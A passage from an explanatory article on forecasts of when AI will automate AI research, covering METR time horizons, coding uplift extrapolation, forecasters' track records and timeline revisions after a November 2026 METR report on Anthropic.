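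Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the famous forecasts are wrong. He puts OpenAI's 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes and Google's at about nine. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he finds that the gap is growing.

This depends heavily on the choice of 80%. If we fit METR's type of curve to the four success rates above, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, which is not far from the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four numbers are too few for a precise estimate, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Still, agents seem to have improved quickly at tasks they used to fail but slowly at becoming reliable. Reliability matters more for a forecast of fully automated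 research, because a company still needs its researchers if somebody has to catch the agents' failures.

A more basic objection to the method is that the list of gaps is incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the complaint that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI systems have closed the old ones. The reply accepted the warning as fair but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job than RE-Bench is. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, forecasters at FutureSearch roughly accepted the prediction for RE-Bench itself but disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about what comes after it.

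The shadow evaluations support the objection. The agents failed largely because they didn't abandon projects that weren't working, and only the last row of the table might cover that.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project also compared reality with the AI 2027 scenario and judged that AI progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction. For *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies, the figure was only 17%. One reason is that the scenario's starting estimate of uplift was too high. The AI Futures Project put uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had once estimated for early 2025. So for about a year, benchmark scores stayed fairly close to the scenario while AI's usefulness fell far behind it.

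### What the forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project no longer relies on RE-Bench. Its next model used METR's time horizon to forecast when AI would reach the *automated coder* milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described "huge weaknesses" in that approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

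The project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, with AI companies' revenue as another guide. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated an uplift of 2x in August, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which implies a date of spring 2028.

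Uplift is a better starting point than a benchmark score because it measures how useful AI is in the work itself, but it is much harder to measure. If uplift in August was 1.2x, the top of the range that METR found in a recent study, the same formula gives 33 months. If it was 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported, the formula gives 13 months. The forecast date therefore ranges from autumn 2027 to spring 2029, depending on which estimate of uplift is used.

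### The record of score forecasts

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

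The errors go in both directions, though. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual top score was 81%. Forecasters knew that companies tuned their models for this benchmark, and they expected scores to level off near 90%. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

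Part of the forecasters' error on SWE-bench probably came from faults in the test. OpenAI's later audit suggested that a model without inside knowledge might be unable to score much above 84%, so the forecasters may have judged the models correctly but not known about the faults.

A forecast of when AI will be able to do research combines the date when it will saturate a benchmark with the time from then until it can do research. Suppose someone predicted in 2025 that AI would saturate a benchmark in 2028 and be able to do research three years later, in 2031. AI then saturates the benchmark in 2026, two years early. If the gap is still three years, AI will be able to do research in 2029. But if developers got the score by training on tasks that a program can check, the models may be no closer than expected to doing the rest of the work. The gap would then be five years, and the 2031 forecast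 would still be right.

Lifland described this pattern in 2025, writing that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him and others, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected. Redwood Research's result also fits, since its author had underestimated models mostly on easily checked tasks.

Benchmark scores that arrive earlier than forecast are still some evidence that automated research will too. More computing power and better training methods usually improve performance on both benchmark tasks and research, and the same evidence led Redwood Research's author to expect faster progress in 2026. But a forecaster who predicted a benchmark score two years too late shouldn't automatically make every other forecast two years earlier.

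### Forecasts after METR's report

Many forecasters revised their dates after METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The AI Futures Project made the largest revision, in a post five days later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
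- A *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all mental work. This is their closest equivalent to artificial general intelligence.

The table compares their forecasts from before and after the report with other people's. It also includes OpenAI's target, which isn't a forecast.

| Who | When | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
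| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland | Before the report | SAR | Median around 2030 | Not stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
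| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Works under human supervision |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Not likely in 2027 | None stated |

These dates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI could meet its target with a system that its researchers supervise every day, while an SAR has to be good enough that the company would rather have it than those researchers. The 2027 forecast is also conditional on companies and governments not slowing development down, so an SAR arriving in 2030 after a slowdown wouldn't make it wrong.

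Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when an SAR will arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of AI systems' gains in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development is automated gives late 2027. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd gets a similar result from the same Anthropic figures, with near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

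The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on data from Anthropic, much of it from the company's own staff or models. If those data exaggerate what AI contributes, all the methods will be wrong in the same way.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the project's older model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was making progress at least roughly as fast as METR's estimate implies, about 1.7 times the historical pace. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Because the model made this result so unlikely, it may be the wrong model, and the few simulations that match the result may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

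How much METR's report should change anyone else's forecast depends on what they expected it to find. The blogger Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made much of this revision months earlier, when the companies described their own progress. Zvi had already done so, and the report changed his mind only a little. Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and anyone who agreed with him has more reason to revise. The size of the revision also depends on how much readers trust evidence they can't see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the public version "is missing too much".

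Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is automating AI research but doesn't think this is much evidence about TED-AI. People who expect slow progress often think that AI will run short of data from fields outside AI research. If they are right, Anthropic's models could still have improved just as fast at what METR measured, so the report provides little evidence for or against their view.

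Suppose, as an invented example, that you gave an SAR a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it did, gave TED-AI a 30% chance of following before the year ended. The chance of TED-AI arriving that year would be 6%. If METR's report led you to raise the first figure to 60% and leave the second unchanged, the chance of TED-AI would rise to 18%. To reach the bottom of Lifland and colleagues' range, you would also have to believe that getting from an SAR to TED-AI is much easier than you had assumed, and METR didn't study that step.

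Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as some forecasts assume. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the latest coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of the computing power is equivalent to making everyone about a quarter less productive. The agents would therefore make staff about 1.3 times as productive, far below the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. However, the survey compared the agents with GPT-5.2, so the 1.3x doesn't include whatever AI had already added to productivity by late 2025.

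OpenAI's models also show less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, while METR found a 90% increase at Anthropic. If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, we would expect more acceleration at OpenAI, whose staff use agents so heavily.

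According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff told the company that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An SAR would have to supply such ideas itself. But researchers working on the first stage of training developed some solutions jointly with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.
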